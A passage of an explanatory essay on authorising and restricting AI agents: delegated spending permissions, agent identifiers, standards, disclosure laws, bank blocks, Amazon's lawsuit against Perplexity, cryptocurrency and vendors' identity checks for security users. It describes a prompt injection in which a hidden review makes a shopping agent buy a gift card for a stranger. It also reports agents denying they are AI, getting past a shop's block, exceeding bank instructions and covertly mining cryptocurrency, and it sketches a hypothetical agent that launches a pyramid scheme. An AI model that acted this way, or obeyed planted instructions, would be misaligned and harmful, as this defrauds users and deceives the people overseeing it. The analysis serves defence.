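When the sub-agent places an order, it shows Northfell both permissions. Northfell checks that Ruth signed the first and her agent signed the second, and that every term of the second falls within the first. It then checks the price against both limits. If *L* is the limit in a permission, and *s* is the amount already spent under it (including by sub-agents), an order costing *a* is acceptable only if

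*s* + *a* ≤ *L*

for every permission in the chain. Here are five orders in sequence.

| Order | Northfell's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent orders a $60 jacket | Refuse | Its permission covers only boots |
| The sub-agent orders boots for $110 | Accept | $110 is within both limits |
| The main agent orders a $95 tent | Refuse | The total would be $205 |
| The main agent orders an $85 tent | Accept | The total is $195 |
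| The sub-agent changes its limit to $500 and orders more boots | Refuse | The change invalidates the main agent's signature |

Northfell charges a card that Ruth has saved with it, so neither agent handles the card number. Northfell can also require the sub-agent to sign each order with a private key that only the sub-agent holds. A thief who copied the two permissions would then also need that key to place an order, whereas a stolen login cookie can be used on its own.

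Narrowing each permission does not by itself keep spending within Ruth's $200 limit. The main agent could give three sub-agents $120 each, so that each permission is narrower than Ruth's but together they allow $360 of spending. Northfell has to keep a running total under Ruth's original permission and process orders one at a time. If two sub-agents each ordered $120 boots at the same moment, and Northfell checked both orders before updating the total, it would accept $240 of purchases. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that the guarantee offered by Bounded Agents, a recent system that enforces budgets, depends on making decisions one at a time.

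Cancelling the permission raises similar problems. If Ruth changes her mind on Friday morning, Northfell will find out only if it checks for cancellations before each order or if someone notifies it. A protocol for sending such notices already exists. Her cancellation should also end the sub-agent's permission, which has no other basis. But an order already waiting in a queue may still go through, and Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed actions can outlast their approvals.

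This example has only two permissions and one shop. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for tracing a longer chain of permissions back to the original person in a way that every service along it could verify. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If Ruth had limited her agent to "camping equipment", one shop might include boots and another might not. South and colleagues suggest that an agent receiving a permission should reply with exactly how it interprets it, so that the user or the first agent can approve that interpretation.

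The arrangement depends on Northfell enforcing the limits. A legal principle called apparent authority gives it a reason to do so. Under this principle, a person can be bound by her representative's actions if others reasonably believe that she authorised them, even if she did not. A shop that had received a signed $200 limit would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed Ruth had approved a $500 order. It is still uncertain how courts will apply the principle to AI agents.

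### Labels, certificates and separate entrances

Other proposals would tell a service more about the agent itself. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier for each *instance*, roughly a single session with a single user. The ID could link to safety documentation, reports of earlier incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

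For example, a user's agent might make scam phone calls through several sub-agents, some of them from different vendors. If the phone company requires IDs, investigators can follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent. Police could also trace the callers' internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A careful user could break the links by copying text by hand from one session into a new one.

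*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats such an ID as one part of a larger system. *Identity binding* would link the agent to a legally responsible person or company, whose name could stay hidden unless an authorised party needed it. *Certification* would let an outside auditor vouch for the agent, for example by confirming that a person regularly reviews its actions. *Agent channels* would give agents a separate entrance to a service. If malicious text started spreading from agent to agent, the service could close that entrance while people kept using the ordinary one.

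The proposals overlap, but each would give Northfell different information.

| Proposal | What Northfell could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which provider's key signed the request | Who the customer is and what she authorised |
| South and colleagues | The customer, the agent and its limits | Whether the agent is doing what she wants |
| Chan and colleagues (2024) | The session and its history | The customer, unless the ID names her |
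| Chan and colleagues (2025) | Possibly a responsible person and an auditor's certificate | Whether the auditor did a proper check |

The last gap has already caused problems with website privacy seals. TRUSTe, now TrustArc, sold websites a seal that vouched for their privacy practices, but often did none of the checks it claimed to do. The 2025 paper cites evidence that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A dishonest site has more to gain than an honest one from a seal that is easy to get, and the operator of a dishonest agent would have the same incentive.

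### Standards and adoption

Otsuka and colleagues assessed the main standards in April 2026 and found none that covered the whole task. These are some of their verdicts.

| Standard or document | Purpose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Identifies running programs | Ready to use, but does not cover permissions |
| OAuth 2.0 | Delegates access to an account | Partial, because it handles only one step of delegation |
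| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools | Partial, because it leaves identity to other standards |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Connects agents to one another | Partial, because it leaves permissions to other standards |
| SAML | Signs employees in to company software | Fails, because it assumes a person with a browser |
| US government concept paper on agent identity | Sets out areas for future work | Useful direction, but no practical instructions |

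In A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes its skills and its operator. The publisher can sign the card, which prevents others from altering it, but nobody checks that the description is true. In MCP, an agent that has logged in to a server can generally use every tool there, so an agent that needs only to read a calendar may also be able to delete it.

The IETF has made some progress since that assessment. Meunier and Major developed Web Bot Auth as a personal proposal until August, and the working group's version replaced it in September. That version is still a draft and will expire in March 2027 unless the group updates it. AIMS, another IETF draft, would link agents to their owners by combining several existing standards. When Otsuka and colleagues read it, its security section contained only the placeholder "TODO Security".

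The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments on its concept paper until 2 April. The paper covers prompt injection as well as authentication and permissions. In February NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, meant to turn such ideas into standards that different companies' products can share.

Few organisations seem to give agents separate identities, even on their own systems. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having independent identities and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. Only 24.4% said they had full visibility of communication between agents. A company whose agents share a key may be unable to tell which of them took a harmful action.

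The tools that agents connect to are often no better. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) reports an April survey of more than 1,900 MCP servers, 99.4% of which had no cryptographic means of verifying identity. Sharif works for a security company and is proposing a remedy, so he has an interest in the result, but the figure is so high that some exaggeration would probably not change the conclusion.

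Neither survey measured how many agents identify themselves to the websites they visit. Meunier and Major state that most web requests carry no signature, but those requests include ones from people's browsers. Some popular browsing agents do not identify themselves by default and instead send the same label as Chrome.

### Duties to disclose that one is an AI

Some laws require disclosure regardless of technical standards. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. The article takes effect in August 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

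Such a duty would require a legitimate company to redesign an agent like the one in the WhatsApp experiment, which denied being an AI whenever anyone asked. A scam syndicate, however, is already breaking more serious laws and has no reason to obey this one.

The duty is also much narrower than a requirement to carry an identifier. It is a duty to inform people, so it does not obviously apply when an agent buys boots from a website without dealing with a person. Even when people know that a correspondent is an AI, they may not know whom to contact about it, as Scott Shambaugh found.

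*AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that EU law does not give agents an identity to which others could attribute their actions. The rules behind the EU's digital identity wallet cover people and organisations, while the AI Act covers AI systems and their output. CEPS wants the EU to build the infrastructure for agent identities. It is right that they are missing, but they would do little for accountability unless each was linked to a person or company that a court could hold responsible.

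Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry visible labels and hidden data that identifies the system that produced it. Japan's AI law makes transparency a principle but sets no penalties. The United States had no federal law on AI identity when Otsuka and colleagues compared these rules. They warn that an agent may satisfy the EU's rules but still break China's.

### A valid signature on a harmful order

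Suppose Northfell adopts all of this, and Ruth's agent reads customer reviews before choosing a tent. One review contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to buy a $190 gift card and email the code to a stranger's address. The agent follows them, and the stranger gets $190 of Ruth's money. The purchase passes every check because the agent's signature is valid, Ruth gave it permission, Northfell is the right shop and the price is under $200.

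The central objection to relying on agent identity is that a signature shows which key signed a request, but not whether the request is safe or whether the user would want it. Otsuka and colleagues call it a "category error" to assume that correct cryptography means correct behaviour. More cryptography would not help. For example, special hardware can prove that an agent is running unaltered code, but Ruth's agent would pass this check because the attacker changed only what it read.

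Bengio and colleagues describe a study that invited the public to attack AI models with prompt injections. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded.

Narrower permissions can still reduce the damage. Ruth had allowed her agent to buy anything at Northfell, including gift cards. The sub-agent could buy only boots, so the shop would have refused to sell it a gift card. If the permission had also fixed the delivery address, an attacker could not have had the boots sent elsewhere, and the worst result would have been an unwanted pair of boots at Ruth's door. South and colleagues argue more generally that if conventional software enforces an agent's permissions, the agent can do only limited harm even after being tricked.

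For purchases, this is a good answer. Otsuka and colleagues consider the most fundamental gap in current systems to be that no one can verify an agent's intentions, but shops do not verify the intentions of human customers either. A company that gives an employee a payment card relies heavily on the card's limit. The answer is weaker for an agent that reads confidential email and writes to people outside the company, because the same permissions that let it send a useful reply would also let it leak a secret.

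Researchers are trying to solve that problem by controlling where information comes from and where it goes. Zhou and Zhang's ToolFence system checks the source of sensitive details in a request. A rule could let Ruth's agent send email to an address from her contacts, but not to one it found in a product review. The agent could still use the review to choose a tent, but not as authorisation for a payment. Zhou and Zhang also stress that permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to someone else, so a system should check each step separately. These methods work only if the software accurately tracks each piece of information as the agent summarises, combines and rewrites it.

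### Agents that leave out their identifiers

A malicious operator can evade an identification system even more simply by not using it. The ticket tout can leave the signature off his agent's requests, and Meunier and Major say that a service can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature. They designed Web Bot Auth for "honest clients" that want services to recognise them. An operator who signs can still abandon a web address that gets a bad reputation and set up another.

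Supporters of agent identifiers reply that services can refuse agents that don't have one. This is practical for a service that only agents use, or that gives agents a separate entry point. It is much harder for an ordinary shop such as Northfell. People's browsers do not sign their requests, so refusing all unsigned requests would turn away nearly all its customers. Other ordinary software has no agent identifier either, and Chan and colleagues (2025) consider it potentially infeasible to extend a system of IDs to all of it.

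Northfell would therefore have to work out which unsigned visitors are agents, and it could not count on CAPTCHAs or behavioural analysis. It could instead ask every unsigned visitor for a personhood credential, but then people would have to prove they were human to buy boots.

A gentler approach is to make identification worthwhile. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues recommend letting unidentified agents use services, but suggest limiting how fast they can make financial transactions. An online shop could also offer identified agents a faster interface with a simpler layout. Encrypted web connections spread in a similar way. No central authority enforced them, but site owners adopted them after browsers began warning people about sites without them. According to the later paper, the incentive to identify would weaken as agents became better at using websites designed for people, and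 agents that shop through an ordinary browser are now on the market.

Refusing every agent that lacks official credentials also harms honest operators. Otsuka and colleagues report that when a company does this, employees who find their agents useful move them to channels the company does not monitor, so it knows less than before. On the open web, large vendors could easily meet a strict requirement, but a hobbyist running an open-weight model at home might not. The rule would then exclude people for lacking resources, whether or not their agents were trustworthy.

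The 2024 paper suggests a free, automatic service that issues identifiers to people who run their own agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates this way. The hobbyist could then get an identifier in seconds, but the tout could also get a new one each time a shop blocked him. Shops would have to restrict each new identifier until it had built up a good record, or accept only identifiers linked to a verified person or company.

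## How websites, banks and payment systems restrict agents

A website or bank can restrict agents even if they carry no identifiers. It runs the system they use, so it can set rules, look for breaches and refuse requests. If Ruth gives her agent her bank password and tells it to pay the gas bill, her bank can limit what the agent does in several ways, but all of them also inconvenience honest customers.

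| Control | What it stops | What it costs honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use that forbid agents | Companies that fear a lawsuit, and customers who obey the terms | Every errand by an agent, however harmless |
| Detection from browser and behaviour | Agents that do not type, click or scroll like people | Access, for people whom the detector mistakes for agents |
| Rate limits | Rapid repetition from one account or address | Speed, for a bookkeeper with 80 invoices to pay |
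| View-only access | Payments and changes to the account | Any errand that involves paying |
| Confirmation by the customer | Payments she would recognise as wrong | Errands that finish while she is asleep |
| Spending caps | Losses above the cap | Large purchases |
| Suspension | Further harm, once someone has noticed the problem | Access to her own money |

Rate limits work best against guessing. A program that makes ten guesses a second can try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in under 17 minutes, but a limit of five guesses an hour would stretch that to 83 days. A rate limit doesn't stop a single bad payment, and it does little to stop a ticket tout who uses 200 accounts to buy one seat each.

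How well confirmation protects a customer depends on how the bank asks for it. Ruth's rail company emails her a code when she logs in, but her agent can read her email, so it can confirm its own request. A fingerprint check in the bank's app would be safer. The bank itself should also display the recipient and the amount, because a hijacked agent could describe a payment to a stranger as the gas bill.

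A spending cap limits the damage whether the agent has made a mistake or someone has hijacked it. Losses can still add up under a daily cap, since £60 a day comes to £1,800 over a 30-day month.

A bank can apply rate limits, confirmations and caps to every customer without having to detect agents. Similarly, simple rules could screen job listings on RentAHuman without identifying who posted them. But a bank can enforce a ban on agents only if it can recognise them.

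### How many people a detector locks out

Wang et al. and Kang et al. both detected every agent they tested, but on sites they had built for the purpose. Kang et al.'s classifier was also much less accurate when it had seen only three requests. A login and a transfer may take only a few requests, and a bank has to decide before the money leaves.

A detector also makes mistakes about people. Let *b* be the share of customers who use agents, *d* the share of those agents that the detector catches, and *f* the share of people it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate). The share of blocked customers who are really people is

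(1 − *b*) × *f* / [(1 − *b*) × *f* + *b* × *d*]

A hypothetical bank has 10 million customers, who each log in once, either themselves or through an agent. Its detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 0.5% of people.

| Customers using agents | Agents blocked | People blocked | Share of those blocked who are people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 950,000 | 45,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 49,500 | 34% |
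| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 49,950 | 84% |

The number of people locked out hardly changes, but when agents are rare, most of the users the bank blocks are people. Repeated logins increase the number of people affected. If each of the 9.9 million people in the middle row logged in 20 times a month, and the errors fell at random, about 940,000 would be blocked at least once.

The detector's errors would probably affect some people more than others. Someone who pastes from a password manager, or who navigates by keyboard because of a disability, may look like an agent, and the detector could block them every time.

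The 0.5% in this example is invented, and a small trial cannot establish a rate that low. If a detector cleared all 56 people in a trial the size of Wang and colleagues', its true false-positive rate could still be about 5%, or half a million people at this bank. A bank can reduce the harm by asking a flagged visitor to confirm the payment in its app instead of blocking her, so that a false alarm delays her by only a few seconds.

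### The banks' restrictions in October 2026

In October 2026 several large American banks chose to restrict agents more broadly. On an earnings call on 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. Its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank blocked some credential-sharing services through which agents could move money, and called sharing credentials in this way insecure. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the executives also said customers could be liable if an agent using their credentials did something they did not want.

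Mills (2026) reported in Axios, largely from unnamed sources, that major banks were finding outside AI agents inside customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents permission and their login details, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their instructions. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them.

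Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The bank could still have blocked agents as a precaution, or blocked agents that customers had invited and that it did not consider rogue. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) lists Wells Fargo among the banks that had restricted or blocked agents, but it cites the Axios story, so it is not independent confirmation.

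The claim that agents exceeded their instructions is the weakest part of the story, because a bank can see that an agent has tried to move £500 but can't see the instruction, which is in the customer's conversation with the agent. Mills's own sources said that many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity. A surprising transfer might be an agent's mistake, the work of a hijacker, or what the customer wanted.

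It is also unclear how well the blocks work. Neither Mills nor Daly reported how many agents the banks had stopped, how many customers they had locked out by mistake, or whether losses had fallen. One bank executive told Mills that agents were hard to tell apart. Banks were planning how to secure accounts and restore customers' access quickly after a serious incident, which suggests they did not expect to keep every agent out.

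### Why lending a password defeats authorisation

An agent that logs in with a bank customer's password gets all the customer's permissions, so the bank cannot limit it to paying one gas bill. The agent could also add a new payee or empty the customer's savings.

To set up a separate connection for the agent, Ruth logs in on the bank's own page and chooses what the agent may do. The bank then gives the agent its own token, and the agent never has her password.

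| | Lent password | Separate connection |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Whatever Ruth can do | What she has chosen, such as reading balances |
| Who appears in the bank's records | Ruth | The agent, acting for Ruth |
| How Ruth ends the access | She changes her password | She cancels that connection |
| What a thief could use | Her whole account | Whatever the connection allows |

Banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken view-only connections, and Mills reported that most banks have authorised similar access for agents or are moving towards it. An agent with only this connection cannot move money, even if someone hijacks it, but it can still leak what it reads. A fraudster could use details such as where Ruth works, what she earns and when her salary arrives.

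An agent with view-only access also cannot pay the gas bill, so Ruth has little reason to stop lending her password. A more useful connection could let the agent pay companies she has already approved, up to a monthly cap. JPMorgan's executives said the bank was working on a safer way to support agents, but EconoTimes gave no details.

Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, told Daly that banks are right to limit or block agents until agents have digital credentials that banks can verify. His organisation is developing standards for such credentials, so he has an interest in banks requiring them. Still, a temporary block is easier to justify at a bank, where one mistake can cost a customer their savings, than at a shop where customers can return what they buy.

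### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main legal test of a shop's power to exclude agents is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI start-up. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the customer's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

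Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to use a browser label that would have identified its agent and let Amazon block it. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered its label to get past the barrier.

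Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly entering customers' accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization". Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's Assistant, although the customers using it had.

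On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney relied on an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company was liable for continuing to use Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The order never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, put it on hold the following week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

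On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges decided the appeal on the meaning of "access", which Judge Milan Smith defined in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) as entering a computer system. He wrote that, on the evidence so far, the customer entered Amazon's system, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the customer's computer but did not contact Amazon's. Smith took this technical account from a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed jointly with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

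The judges also worried that, under Amazon's interpretation, a customer who used the Assistant might be guilty of helping Perplexity break into Amazon's computers. They thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to criminalize shopping this way.

Smith limited the decision to the evidence in this case and left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounted to access. The facts would differ for an agent whose maker runs the browser on its own servers, because those servers would contact Amazon directly. Rijo (2026) therefore went further than the court in concluding, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. Smith also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers.

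On 10 September, the appeals court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In late September the case was back before the district court, with no injunction in force and no final ruling on whether Perplexity had broken the law.

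Amazon has also blocked agents without a court order. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, so the block suggests that a large website can sometimes recognise an agent that does not identify itself. The block may not last, since Comet is said to have got past Amazon's barrier quickly in 2025.

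### Security and competition

In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) objected on security grounds that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. It also complained that an agent that hides its identity interferes with Amazon's efforts to manage the risk. When it asked for the rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). This is reasonable, because if a faulty agent started ordering the wrong goods for thousands of people, Amazon could see the pattern across their accounts, while each customer would see only her own mistaken order.

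Amazon's evidence was thin, however. Smith noted that only one of the security risks in its expert's statement involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks and that the expert could not fully reproduce them. Meta also disputes Amazon's claim that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. It says the agent can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them.

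Perplexity argued that the real purpose of the ban was to stifle competition, promote Amazon's own AI tools and let Amazon "bombard" customers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and some of its complaints have little to do with security. In its letter, Amazon objected that Comet did not let customers add products to an existing delivery. It has also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Customers who dislike the results can stop using the agent, and Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

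Civil liberties groups were separately concerned about the reach of the criminal law. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. That concern is compatible with thinking that Perplexity should have labelled its agent.

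Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, told Bloomberg that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Security is a good reason to require openness, but a much weaker reason to let a shop refuse an agent that identifies itself, protects customers' passwords and keeps to the limited access it is given. A dominant shop with its own agent also has a commercial motive to refuse rival agents.

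A right to refuse every agent also discourages developers from identifying their agents. Amazon would have blocked Comet if the agent had identified itself, so Perplexity had good reason to leave the label out. A fair test of how far security explains a shop's restrictions would be whether the shop gives rivals' labelled agents the same access as its own.

### Payments as a control point

When a website fails to stop an agent, a bank or payment company often still has a chance to. Marino and Juels (2025) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that people generally have to hold and move ordinary money through banks and similar institutions. These institutions check their customers' identities, can monitor or halt payments and freeze accounts, and can often reverse payments made in error. The bank that saved the retired physician from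 a scam did not need to know whether a person or an agent had deceived him.

This control is imperfect because a criminal can receive money through an account that someone else opened, and cautious banks also decline legitimate purchases. But a bank can stop many kinds of fraud without having to recognise an agent.

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency removes this control. A cryptocurrency keeps its records on a *blockchain*, a ledger with copies on many computers, so no single company can refuse or undo a transaction. Anyone with a wallet's private key can spend its contents. The ledger is public, but it usually identifies the parties by addresses derived from their keys, not by name.

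Giving an agent a wallet is easy. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, offers a toolkit called AgentKit for the purpose, and a payment standard called x402 lets websites charge agents in *stablecoins*, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value against ordinary money. Marino and Juels describe three incidents involving agents and cryptocurrency:

- An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000.
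- An attacker tricked an agent called AIxbt into sending about $100,000.
- An agent that Alibaba's researchers were developing opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had told it to do.

A bank might have questioned the first two payments. The third incident was a misuse of computing power, so payment checks would not have prevented it.

They are more worried about *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. In their hypothetical example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The scheme could keep taking victims' money even after the agent was turned off, because in most cases nobody can alter or delete a smart contract, including whoever created it.

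Marino and Juels accept that criminals have used cryptocurrency in these ways for years, but think that agents add scale, speed and a tendency to err or pursue the wrong goal. The pyramid scheme illustrates the difference, because the operator never asked for a fraud. That example is hypothetical, though, and none of the real incidents they describe involves a harmful contract that nobody could stop.

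A stronger reply is that cryptocurrency still passes through companies that can intervene. Exchanges, which convert it into ordinary money, often have to identify their customers. Some wallet providers hold their customers' keys, and stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. Investigators can sometimes connect an address to a person when the money reaches an exchange. Marino and Juels accept this, but answer that a user can choose an exchange with lax checks or send the money through a *mixer*, a service that obscures where it came from. As more businesses accept stablecoins directly, fewer users will need an exchange.

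On this evidence, cryptocurrency weakens the control but does not remove it. An agent that needs a train ticket still has to pay a company that may accept only cards, and an operator who wants to pay rent will probably need ordinary money at some point. But the checks on cards and ordinary money may come days after the harm, and they work only if somebody is looking for the money. When OpenAI's agent made a payment from a stranger's wallet, there was no bank to question it, and OpenAI took months to discover the payment.

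Operators can restore some of the protection by keeping little money in an agent's wallet. Lobstar Wilde could not have sent $450,000 from a wallet that held only $200. Marino and Juels also propose testing agents' blockchain abilities before release, adapting fraud detection to recognise agents' transactions, and adding kill switches to the contracts that agents create. A kill switch has to be in the contract's code before the agent publishes it, so a fraudster could leave it out.

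## Checks on who may use capable models and computing power

An operator who keeps an agent's money outside the banking system still needs a model and a computer to run it on. The companies that supply these can check a customer before the agent does anything, whereas a bank may notice a problem only when money moves.

Suppose the rail company hires a small security firm to try to break into its ticketing system before a criminal does. The firm asks a hosted model for code that gets past the login page. A ticket tout could send an identical request, so the model's vendor cannot decide from the text alone whether to help.

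The vendor can check the firm's *identity* from its registration number and a director's passport, and the firm's *purpose* by asking for the rail company's written permission. After granting access, the vendor can check the firm's *behaviour* by monitoring its requests to the model. A real passport doesn't show that its owner is honest, and a firm with a genuine contract may use the same tools against someone else. Behaviour is harder to fake, but the vendor sees it only after the work has begun.

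### What vendors ask of ordinary customers

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that use its API. A representative submits a government identity document and a matching selfie. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, staff cannot override the result or give details of a decision, but an organisation that fails keeps the access it already had. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) quotes an analyst who pointed out that the check covers the organisation, not each person using its account.

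Individuals may also have to verify their identity. OpenAI occasionally asks users for government ID, and its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says there are no exceptions. Anthropic verifies some Claude users too, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, by the research company Forrester. Forrester sees little need for such checks on simple questions and expects that some users may switch to other services.

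### Programmes for trusted security workers

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a separate programme for people who need help with hacking for legitimate reasons. Anthropic launched its programme in mid-April 2026 and later replaced its single level of access with three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* (updated 6 October) describes. OpenAI restricted a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers.

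| Tier | Who can join | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals from the stronger GPT-6 Astra, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
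| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Everyone else can use the companies' general models for ordinary security work, such as reviewing code or patching a known flaw, but those models are more likely to refuse their requests for a working attack. They cannot use OpenAI's specialised models. Even organisations in Daybreak Red need further approval to use the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, and can use it only from network addresses they have registered.

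The rail company's testers would need Anthropic's Red Team tier. A small firm without a recognised accreditation must show that it registered as a business at least a year ago, advertises testing services and employs at least two certified testers. It must also provide a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, and confirm that it runs background checks on staff. Because it works for clients, it then needs a second approval for that service. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the Specialized tier.

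These are mostly checks on identity and purpose. Anthropic also checks behaviour by requiring most members to let it retain their data, so that it can look for misuse. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI warns approved members that its models may still refuse requests, and lets them use the programme only on systems they own or have permission to test.

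In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's programme to a bank's duties to learn what a customer's normal activity looks like and to examine riskier customers more closely. Helton, who works in security, was unsure whether Anthropic's motive was safety or protection from lawsuits, though it could well be both.

### False stories and resold access

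*Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI's application form for organisations, describes the company's checks as a way to reduce the risk of harm in combination with other safeguards, and OpenAI does not expect them to stop everyone.

The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 shows how a purpose check can fail, because the spies posed as security testers. The current programme would require proof of such a claim. A government's intelligence service could still afford to register a front company, hire two certified testers and wait a year, although doing so would be expensive for a ticket tout.

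Vendors' threat reports describe accounts that the vendors caught and closed. The reports are good evidence that monitoring catches some abuse, but they can't show how much it misses. Closing an account also may not end its owner's access to the model, because the owner can buy access from someone else.

Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre named "illegal API resellers" as one source of models for the attacks it saw in autumn 2026. A reseller obtains a working account, perhaps by stealing its key or paying someone to verify it, and passes customers' requests through it. The vendor sees only the account holder, who may have a real passport and a clean record. Reselling access this way is like renting out a personhood credential, except that one account can serve many buyers.

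Some of the new rules make theft harder. Anthropic requires members to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a thief who copies one can use it for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, its Defense tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that OpenAI would require individual members to sign in with a physical security key from 1 September, though OpenAI later gave the deadline as 1 October. A thief would need to steal the device as well as the password.

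None of this stops a member from willingly reselling access, since she has the device. Anthropic forbids members to serve customers without separate approval, and does not yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts. A reseller can ignore these rules, but her account may then contain requests about dozens of unrelated targets, which is a good reason to monitor behaviour after the passport check.

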